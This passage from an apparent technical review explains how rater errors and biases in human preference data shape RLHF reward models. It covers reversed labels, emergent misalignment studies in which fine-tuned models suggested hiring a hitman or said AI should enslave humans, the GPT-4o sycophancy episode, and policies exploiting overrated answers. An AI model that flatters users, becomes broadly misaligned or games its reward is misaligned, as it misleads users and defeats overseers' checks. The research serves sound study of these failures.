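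Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that a worker's error rates are the same for every item. Han and colleagues tested it on about 4,000 dental X-rays that five dentists had each checked for early tooth decay, and on about 3,000 pairs of sentences labelled by online workers. The model failed their tests of how well it reproduced the pattern of votes. In particular, it predicted less agreement than there was, because it ignored differences in difficulty between items. If an item misleads most raters in the same way, the model will probably treat their wrong answer as correct.

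On questions of taste or value, correcting raters who seem reversed can do more harm than leaving their labels unchanged. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer a blunt answer and 30% always prefer a gentle one. The algorithm would classify the 30% as reversed and count their votes for bluntness, so a real disagreement would look like unanimity. This is worse than down-weighting the 30%, which would only reduce their influence. The method is therefore suitable only where the specification gives one right answer.

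### Every label reversed

If every comparison in a dataset is reversed, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the same scores with the opposite sign. The optimal policy then favours worse answers as strongly as it should have favoured better ones.

A bug at OpenAI once had the same effect as consistently reversed labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes how a code change flipped the sign of the reward while a language model was being trained to continue text in a positive tone. The paper notes that this would usually produce incoherent text. That is probably because the reward included a KL penalty for moving away from normal language, and flipping its sign would reward the model for doing so. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the two flips cancelled and the penalty still worked. The model therefore kept writing fluently while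 being trained to produce the text that people would rate lowest.

The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, but the model soon wrote only that kind of text, even when the opening was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues call the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggest giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord that lets workers at a Toyota factory stop the production line.

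In this case the raters' judgements were correct, and the error came afterwards. A developer who swapped the columns for "chosen" and "rejected" answers would get much the same result. The penalty would keep its proper sign, so the output would be just as fluent. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual check, would also look normal if those comparisons came from the same reversed file. Reading a few of the policy's answers would expose the problem at once.

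### One reversed rater in a pool

A single reversed rater is much less dangerous. Suppose one rater in ten misreads the buttons, and the developer assigns pairs at random. The effect is the same as randomly flipping 10% of all labels, so the better answer still leads, but by a smaller margin.

For nearly even pairs, 100,000 labels from this pool carry only as much information as 64,000 clean ones, even though the reversed rater supplied just 10,000 of them. Removing that rater would leave 90,000 good labels, and reversing the rater's labels would restore all 100,000. Xie and colleagues' method, which lets reliability vary by rater but never be negative, could at best ignore the rater.

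Diluting reversed labels with correct ones depends on assigning raters to questions at random. If a rater who consistently reverses labels supplies only 5% of all labels but 60% of those on medical questions, the reward model learns to prefer the worse answers to those questions.

### One reversed topic

Reversing the labels on one topic may also damage the model's behaviour on others, because a model uses the same internal features for many topics. Research since 2025 has found that training on bad answers in one area can change behaviour in unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. Most of these studies trained models to imitate example answers rather than to learn from comparisons between answers, so they are indirect evidence about raters' errors.

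Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported the original finding in 2025 and then in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code without a warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband could hire a hitman, and it said that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4o gave no such answers before this training, while the later GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same training.

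The apparent reason for a bad answer seems to matter. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, training on the same code did not produce similar behaviour. They suggest that the model learns from the intent the answers imply. If so, a reversed medical label might teach a model more than the medical error itself, because it rewards giving bad advice to someone who asked for good advice.

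Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect when they trained models on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The researchers also trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, with an AI grader that rewarded wrong answers. This is closer to RLHF with reversed labels, since the model received only scores and had no bad examples to copy. In many of the tests, it too became misaligned well beyond the training topic.

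Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that normally accompanies quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a model learns many kinds of character from its initial training text, and that playing a bad one is an easy way to produce bad answers on the training topic. In their account, the model then plays that character on other topics too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark study, notes that the reason for such broad effects remains contested.

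How much bad data this takes depends on the other data mixed in with it. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. In a similar experiment, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on data that was between 10% and 90% correct. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and mixed recipes for poisonous fish dishes with safe recipes for other food.

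| Study | Bad examples | Rest of the data | Share of bad data at which unrelated answers became misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Secure code | 75%, mildly |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong financial, health or legal advice | Correct advice | Above about 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong code | Correct code | No effect at any share tested |
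| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Ordinary conversations | Almost no effect up to 90% on plain questions; 5% if the prompt asked for a Python string |

Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about smaller shares of bad data. In their results, they describe the effects of 10% to 25% bad data as insignificant, but in their discussion they warn of a steep drop in safety. Their 75% figure comes from the plotted results and is probably safer to use.

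The last row of the table suggests that good data can hide the problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o models trained on 20% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 22% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, as in a coding task. A model trained on 20% poisonous fish recipes behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer whose labels are reversed on one topic might therefore test the model on general questions and find nothing wrong.

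Hidden damage also makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to almost zero by training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that further training on 10,000 good conversations still left misaligned answers to prompts that resembled coding tasks. Wang and colleagues did find an earlier warning sign. The internal pattern became more active with only 5% bad data, when their behavioural tests still showed no change.

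The effect of bad data also depends on which bad examples it contains, not just on their share. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing a selected 20% of the bad examples could lower a model's misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples were removed.

Not every model reacts this way. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with models trained on secure code. Only two became more misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment appeared late, after the models had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Betley and colleagues had been less hopeful about early stopping,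 based on a single 32-billion-parameter model that kept improving at the task after misalignment began.

Puri and Prakash (2026) provide more direct evidence about raters in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, which used comparisons. They further trained two open reward models on 1,000 pairs from one topic, either medicine or finance, always marking the harmful answer as the winner. In one pair, a parent asks about a toddler's first seizure. The winning answer says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, and the losing one says a doctor should see the child that day.

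The original models never preferred the harmful answer in the test pairs. After training on reversed medical labels, one of them preferred it in 86% of pairs on seven other topics, from law to home repairs. After training on reversed finance labels, it did so in 97%. A control model, trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, chose the harmful answer in about 10% of pairs. The reversed models lost only 5 points on a standard test of reward models, so a developer who relied on that test could easily miss the change.

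The reversal did not extend to pairs built from Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions, where the same model preferred the harmful answer only 17% of the time after the medical training and 37% after the financial training. Puri and Prakash conclude that it had learned something narrower than a general preference for harm. They did not train a policy on the reversed scores, so the effect on a finished model remains a plausible guess. When they trained language models directly on the same pairs with DPO, the shift was much smaller, and none of 800 answers to the open-ended questions was misaligned.

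The experiment also didn't test whether correct labels would offset the reversed ones, because every pair in the extra training was reversed. In an ordinary dataset, correct labels on other topics would counteract them. After the first 10 of 63 training steps, or about 160 pairs, the models still preferred the sound answer in more than 90% of cases, so it took more than a handful of bad labels to do the damage.

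## Why does a bias tied to a topic or a style become a learned value?

A reward model learns any bias that most raters share, even one they would reject on reflection, because the bias helps it predict their choices.

### Two ways to be biased about a topic

Suppose a user asks how to treat back pain. One answer recommends gentle exercise and has an intended value of 2.0. The other recommends herbal tea and has an intended value of 1.2. Unbiased raters would prefer the exercise answer in 69% of comparisons.

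Raters who dislike health questions and mark both answers down equally still choose exercise 69% of the time, because a shift that depends only on the prompt cancels out when the answers are compared. Raters fond of natural remedies might add 1.4 points to the tea alone. That puts exercise 0.6 points below the tea, so raters choose exercise only 35% of the time and the reward model learns to score the tea higher.

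Raters who had studied the question and truly valued the tea 0.6 points more would vote the same way. In the equation for a rater's report, the intended value u(x,y) and the bias d_j(x,y) appear only as a sum, so if all raters share a bias, no number of labels can separate the two. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that preference data may not distinguish features of an answer that matter from features that merely accompany quality.

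Educational testers know a similar problem as differential item functioning. A test question has it if people of equal ability have different chances of getting it right because they belong to different groups. A maths question about cricket scores, for example, may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game. In a simple model,

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − b − δ·g,

where θ is the pupil's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and g is 1 for pupils who don't know cricket and 0 for the rest. The difficulty b lowers everyone's chances equally, much as harshness about a topic lowers every answer's score. The term δ puts one group at a disadvantage, as the raters' fondness for herbal remedies does to the exercise answer.

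Testers estimate δ by comparing pupils from the two groups who have the same total score. Similarly, a developer can match pairs of answers on quality and check whether the one with bullet points wins more often. The AI judges in Sachdeva and Boudol's study had a bias of this form, since their threshold for hate speech depended on which group a comment was about. But matching requires a fair measure of ability or quality. If every question on the test is about cricket, the total scores are biased too, and no single question stands out. Likewise, if a developer's measure of quality comes from the same raters, it contains their shared bias.

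### When the majority is wrong

Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015), in *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, studied a shared bias in Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers decided whether each picture showed a smooth galaxy, a disk or an artefact. Their data covered 91,000 galaxies with an average of 27 votes each.

On 23% of the pictures, the majority of 20 volunteers disagreed with the reference answer. Independent errors would not produce that, because if each volunteer were right 70% of the time on every picture, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Experts had traced significant biases to three measurable features of the pictures. One was the size of the galaxy, and over much of the size range, the majority called too few galaxies smooth.

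Kamar and colleagues extended Dawid and Skene's confusion matrix so that the error rates depend on the picture:

row c of the matrix for picture i = softmax(x_i·Ω_c + ε_c).

Here c is the true category, x_i is a list of 52 features of the picture, Ω_c holds a weight for each feature, and ε_c is a constant. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The model can therefore learn that people mistake smooth galaxies for disks mainly when the galaxies are certain sizes. The best version combined this shared matrix with a separate one for each volunteer.

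In one run with 1,000 galaxies, the majority vote was right 76% of the time and the new model 94%. The model corrected three quarters of the majority's mistakes and changed only one correct answer to a wrong one. It needed reference labels for all the galaxies in the training half of the data. Those labels depended on a correction that experts had designed by hand, so the model was partly learning to reproduce that correction.

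Extra votes could not replace reference labels. Dawid and Skene's algorithm became less accurate as the number of votes per galaxy rose from three, probably because the extra votes made it more confident in mistakes that the volunteers shared.

### When do raters reward agreement?

The most studied bias of this kind in language models is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Whether an answer is sycophantic depends on the prompt as well as the answer, since "muscle can turn into fat" agrees with one user and contradicts another. Raters can therefore reward agreement with both sides of a debate, so including equal numbers of prompts from each side doesn't remove the bias.

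In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic found sycophancy in five AI assistants and looked for a cause in human preference data. They found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a lean makes the trained model more sycophantic. They consider a prompt that contains a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, say nothing about how raters value agreement. Only a mixed pair, with one answer of each kind, does. Let P be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in a mixed pair. The mixed-pair bias statistic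 is

B(x) = average over mixed pairs of log[P/(1 − P)].

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, each logarithm equals the agreeing answer's reward minus the correcting answer's reward. B(x) is the average of these differences, so it equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. If B(x) is positive, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward on that prompt.

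Most raters can prefer agreement even though B(x) is negative. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are mild and each beats a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% endorse something dangerous and win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all mixed comparisons. But a 60% win rate has a log-odds of only 0.41, while a 1% win rate has a log-odds of −4.6, so

B(x) = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ −0.1.

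Shapira and colleagues prove that a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins, however large the share of comparisons that agreement wins.

When the votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the sign of B(x) is less reliable. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B(x) is 0.32 but the learned reward favours correction by 0.07. They show that B(x) still predicts the right sign if it exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the model's predicted vote shares and all shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. For example, if the shares lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, B(x) has to exceed 0.22.

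### From a biased reward to a sycophantic policy

The effect on the policy follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Then

share agreeing after training − share agreeing before = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z(x).

The covariance is over the starting policy's answers, and Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over them. (Shapira and colleagues define β as the inverse of the β used here, so their larger β means stronger optimisation.) Training makes the policy more sycophantic exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average exp(r/β) than other answers.

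Because A is either 0 or 1, the change can also be written as

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x),

where p is the share of agreeing answers before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. The factor p(1 − p) protects a model that already holds firm. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction and β is 0.5. A model that agreed half the time will agree 73% of the time after training, but one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 2.7%.

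The average weights also show the limits of B(x). In the dangerous-answers example, the average reward favours correction. But a very low reward can only reduce an answer's weight to nearly zero, while the mild agreeing answers keep weights above 1. With β at 1 and a starting policy that agrees half the time, the trained policy agrees 57% of the time. Agreement falls below half only if β is above about 10, and then only slightly. The sign of B(x) is therefore a guide to the effect of weak optimisation, and raters' strong dislike of a few dangerous answers won't necessarily stop strong optimisation from making a model agree more often.

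Shapira and colleagues tested the predictions on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with open reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

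They then used a separate language model to write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

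Shapira and colleagues did not measure B(x) in the raters' votes, so the experiment supports the step from reward to behaviour better than the step from raters to reward. They also produced the two kinds of answers with different instructions, one asking for support and the other for accuracy, and they acknowledge that part of the measured gap may therefore reflect an encouraging or confident tone.

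As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising on a given prompt is

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative.

The penalty makes the two average weights equal, so training no longer favours agreement. In the example with β at 1, m₁ is 1.35 and m₀ is 1, so the penalty is 0.30. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalised policy is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one.

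They have not tested the penalty in training, and it would leave the starting model's sycophancy in place. Because a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, they suggest a single average value. The developer must also be able to detect when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. If the detector misses some cases, the policy can learn to exploit them, for instance by agreeing through selective framing.

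### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

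OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

As with the sum of helpfulness and safety scores earlier, changing the relative weights can move the flattering answer above the honest one even though nobody's judgement has changed.

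The company's checks before the release didn't stop it. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs ratings, so it was likely to share their bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

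Whether the ratings were mistaken depends on the standard. Many users may have accurately reported that they enjoyed the reply. But OpenAI's specification discourages sycophancy, so by that standard the ratings favoured the wrong answers.

The case also fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a user with a false belief will tend to reward a reply that agrees with it. An independent rater may favour the supportive reply out of politeness but is less likely to hold the same false belief. Thumbs ratings do come from the person who wrote the prompt, but OpenAI's account doesn't separate this effect from the others.

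### Confidence and dialect

Raters can also miss errors because of how an answer sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either with authority or with caution. Online workers then marked which kinds of error each answer contained, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind themselves.

The workers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. A reward model trained on the workers' judgements would probably penalise the more accurate style.

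Overall quality scores from other workers had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed. This doesn't prove that confidence raised the scores, because good answers may also sound more confident. Factual errors counted little toward the overall scores, while refusing to answer lowered them most. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same level of perceived quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

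A rater who misses an error in a confident answer has made a mistake by their own standard, so more time or access to sources could help. Dialect can also bias raters, and more time may not fix that. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that widely used datasets linked markers of African American English with toxicity. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect as offensive. Annotators who were told a tweet's dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

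When annotators compare two answers, a prejudice against a dialect matters if only one answer uses it. A reward model can then learn to prefer standard English even when the user writes in the dialect and would like a reply in it.

### Reward models can exaggerate a style bias

The learned bias can be stronger than the raters' own. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more sycophantic or vaguer, while trying to keep the rest the same. For each feature, they then compared the choices of four reward models on 100 pairs with the majority choice of three people.

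Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39% of cases. They disagreed most about jargon and vagueness, doing so in more than half the pairs. When two answers differed in these features, people on average slightly preferred the one with less of the feature (mean correlation −0.12), while a reward model preferred the one with more (+0.36).

The biases in the training data were much weaker. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54% of the time, and answers with lists beat answers without them 66% of the time. In ordinary data, jargon and lists often accompany qualities such as expertise or thoroughness. A reward model may learn to reward the feature instead of the quality, and then overrate an answer that has only the feature.

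The results differ by feature. The reward models' preference for lists matched people's fairly well, and they favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did. But AI models used as judges chose the sycophantic answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Only three people judged each pair, so some of the disagreement is noise in the human majority.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the exaggeration by adding new training pairs in which the losing answer had more of the unwanted feature. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement about vagueness fell by 23 points, but disagreement about sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already favoured sycophantic answers slightly less than people did, so the extra training widened that gap.

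*SteerRM* (2026) describes a method that avoids retraining. The method compares the reward model's internal activity on answers that differ only in format, finds the features that respond to format, and suppresses them when the model scores new answers.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model using GRPO with a penalty for each word fragment it wrote. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also sounded more confident and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

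The usual correction estimates how much the reward depends on a feature φ(x,y), such as length, and subtracts that part:

new reward = old reward − g · φ(x,y).

The developer estimates g on a fixed set of answers, where the corrected reward no longer depends on length. But training then moves the policy towards different answers, where length may relate differently to confidence and quality. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on the fixed answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias elsewhere. To tell them apart, a developer has to examine answers from the newly trained policy and track several features at once. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with the evidence needed to show that it had worked.

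### Finding biases nobody thought to look for

All of these studies began with a suspected bias. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, search preference data without a list of suspects. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert both answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then describes each difference with about four of 32 learned features.
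2. Show a language model the pairs in which a feature is strongest, and ask it to describe the feature in words.
3. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

The features captured about two thirds of a full reward model's advantage over chance in predicting raters' choices. Applied to seven datasets, the method found strong and sometimes contradictory tastes:

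| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by users of a public chatbot site) | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| PRISM (conversations about values and contested topics) | States firm opinions on contested topics | −8 points |
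| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the result for sustainability, because three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model might still learn to penalise the subject itself, even when it is relevant.

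On LMArena, many of the refusals that users voted against were correct responses to harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its performance on other tests did not fall significantly.

Someone had to judge that a safe refusal is better than the harmful answer the user asked for, because the method alone couldn't identify those labels as wrong. For other features, there is no correct preference. In the Community Alignment data, most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

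### Will a better learner learn the errors better?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that greater ability makes this problem worse. He says raters' errors are regular enough to describe and predict, so the best explanation of their answers includes the errors. A learner that explains the answers perfectly will therefore learn the errors too, and greater ability doesn't prevent this because the errors are in the data. He concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would be lethal.

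Training fits the reward to the raters' actual votes, so a bias tied to a topic or a style can become part of the learned reward. In the herbal tea example, a reward that includes the raters' bias makes an average label 1.27 times as probable as the true reward does. After 20 such labels, the biased reward typically makes the data more than 100 times as probable.

But the same regularity can make an error easier to correct. The galaxy model could fix the volunteers' mistakes on new pictures because the mistakes depended on the galaxy's size and other measurable features. Movva and colleagues could improve a reward model by reversing 1,000 labels because one feature identified which labels to reverse. Both corrections used information from outside the votes, as Yudkowsky's argument implies they must.

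A capable model may already have some of that information. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, trained strong language models on labels written by much weaker ones. The researchers measured how far the strong student rose above its supervisor:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

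A value of 0 means the student is only as good as its supervisor, and 1 means the bad labels did no harm. On standard language tasks, students usually did better than their supervisors. When an extra loss term reinforced the student's own confident predictions, GPT-4 trained by a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2 performed close to GPT-3.5. A strong model has already learned much of what separates right answers from wrong ones, and the labels mainly specify which task to perform.

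The results were much worse for reward models, the case closest to RLHF, where students typically recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also warn that human supervision may work less well than their experiments suggest, because strong models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and may find human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that a student's gains over its supervisor depended heavily on the two having learned different things. If both have learned the same error, the student has no basis for correcting the label. The study also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, which is a concern when one AI model labels data for another.

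A strong student should therefore be best at correcting for scattered slips and for factual errors it can recognise from what it has already learned. If a tired rater accepts a wrong date in a confident answer, the student may have learned the right one. But this helps only if the student treats the label as evidence about the truth. A reward model is trained to predict the rater's choice, so if raters regularly miss wrong dates in confident answers, it predicts their choices better by ignoring the dates.

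The evidence is less encouraging for errors tied to a visible style. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had a stronger bias towards jargon than their training data, even though people disliked the added jargon when they saw it in isolation. In the sycophancy tests, larger reward models favoured agreement on at least as many prompts as smaller ones, though the largest had only 7 billion parameters. These studies did not train strong students on weak labels, so they don't rule out a benefit at larger scales.

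General knowledge helps even less with questions of taste or values. A strong model can have learned that muscle doesn't turn into fat, whatever the raters say, but no fact about the world determines how blunt it should be about a user's poem. Unless the specification covers the case, the raters' choices may be the model's main evidence.

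## Why can a small error grow when a model is trained hard against it?

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set of comparisons measures how well it judges typical answers, but training moves the policy towards the answers with the highest scores. An answer can score highly because it is very good or because the reward model overrates it, so overrated answers are more common among the top scores than in the test set.

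### Choosing the best of many answers

Suppose a model writes plain and flattering answers equally often, and the true values of each kind are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model scores every plain answer correctly and every flattering one 0.1 too high. It misranks a random pair only if a plain answer is better than a flattering one by less than 0.1, so it ranks about 95% of pairs correctly.

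Suppose the developer now samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. One answer in 20 is both flattering and good enough to score above 1, which no plain answer can do. If the sample contains such an answer, the developer keeps a flattering one. Otherwise, the developer keeps flattering and plain answers about equally often. For larger N, the share of chosen answers that are flattering is therefore about 1 − (0.95^N)/2.

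| N | Winners that are flattering | Samples in which the truly best answer loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 55% | 5% |
| 4 | 59% | 9% |
| 16 | 78% | 28% |
| 64 | 98% | 48% |

The usual accuracy test corresponds to the row for N = 2. The reward model is the same in every row, and only the strength of selection changes. At N = 16 the bias lowers the average true value of the winners only from 0.94 to 0.93, because flattering answers are as good as plain ones in this example. The drop would be larger if flattering answers were worse. Shapira and colleagues saw the same growth with N in their sycophancy tests, on prompts where the reward favoured agreement.

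Random errors are less harmful under selection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals the true value plus independent noise. If both follow a normal distribution, each extra point of score brings, on average,

variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of noise)

points of true value. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is real. The best of 16 answers would then be 1.25 standard deviations better than average, compared with 1.77 without noise. Selection wastes some of its effort on lucky errors, but stricter selection still finds better answers.

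### Over-optimisation

With other kinds of error, true value rises at first and then falls as selection becomes stricter. This is called over-optimisation. Suppose true values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but one answer in 1,000 is worthless and the reward model scores it above all the others. The reward model still ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. Choosing the best of 16 answers raises the average true value from 0.50 to 0.93, and the average peaks at 0.94 with about 31 answers. With 1,000 answers, 63% of samples contain a worthless one, so the average falls to 0.37. With 5,000, it is almost zero.

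Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such curves at OpenAI. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a policy against the small models and scored the results with the large one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed

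- d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes how quickly the policy improves at first, and β, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient, describes how quickly errors offset that improvement. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

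Larger reward models and more data led to higher true rewards. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The large model always marked the answer it scored higher as the winner, so this experiment had no labelling mistakes. The decline came from what the small models failed to learn. A bias shared by human raters would not show up in such a curve, because the large model, which stands in for the raters, would have the same bias and count it as quality.

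Over-optimisation can also happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the over-optimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

The 2022 experiments found no clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

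√min(log M, K).

The derivation of this law assumes that the answers' true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. The law also closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the data can't support further optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the developer can allow about twice the KL divergence, but the attainable gain grows by only 41%.

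The law still holds when labels contain the ordinary noise of the Bradley-Terry model. Aouad and colleagues did not study biases that raters share, and there is no reason to expect that more comparisons would make those biases safe to optimise against.

### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty discourages a policy from giving answers that were rare at the start, which should limit the damage from overrated answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail to do this if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

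The policy can exploit such errors by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally giving a hugely overrated answer. If it gives an answer overrated by t with probability 1/t, its average reward rises by about 1, however large t is. The cost in KL divergence is about

(1/t) · log(1/(t·q)),

where q is the chance that the starting policy gives an answer overrated by at least t.

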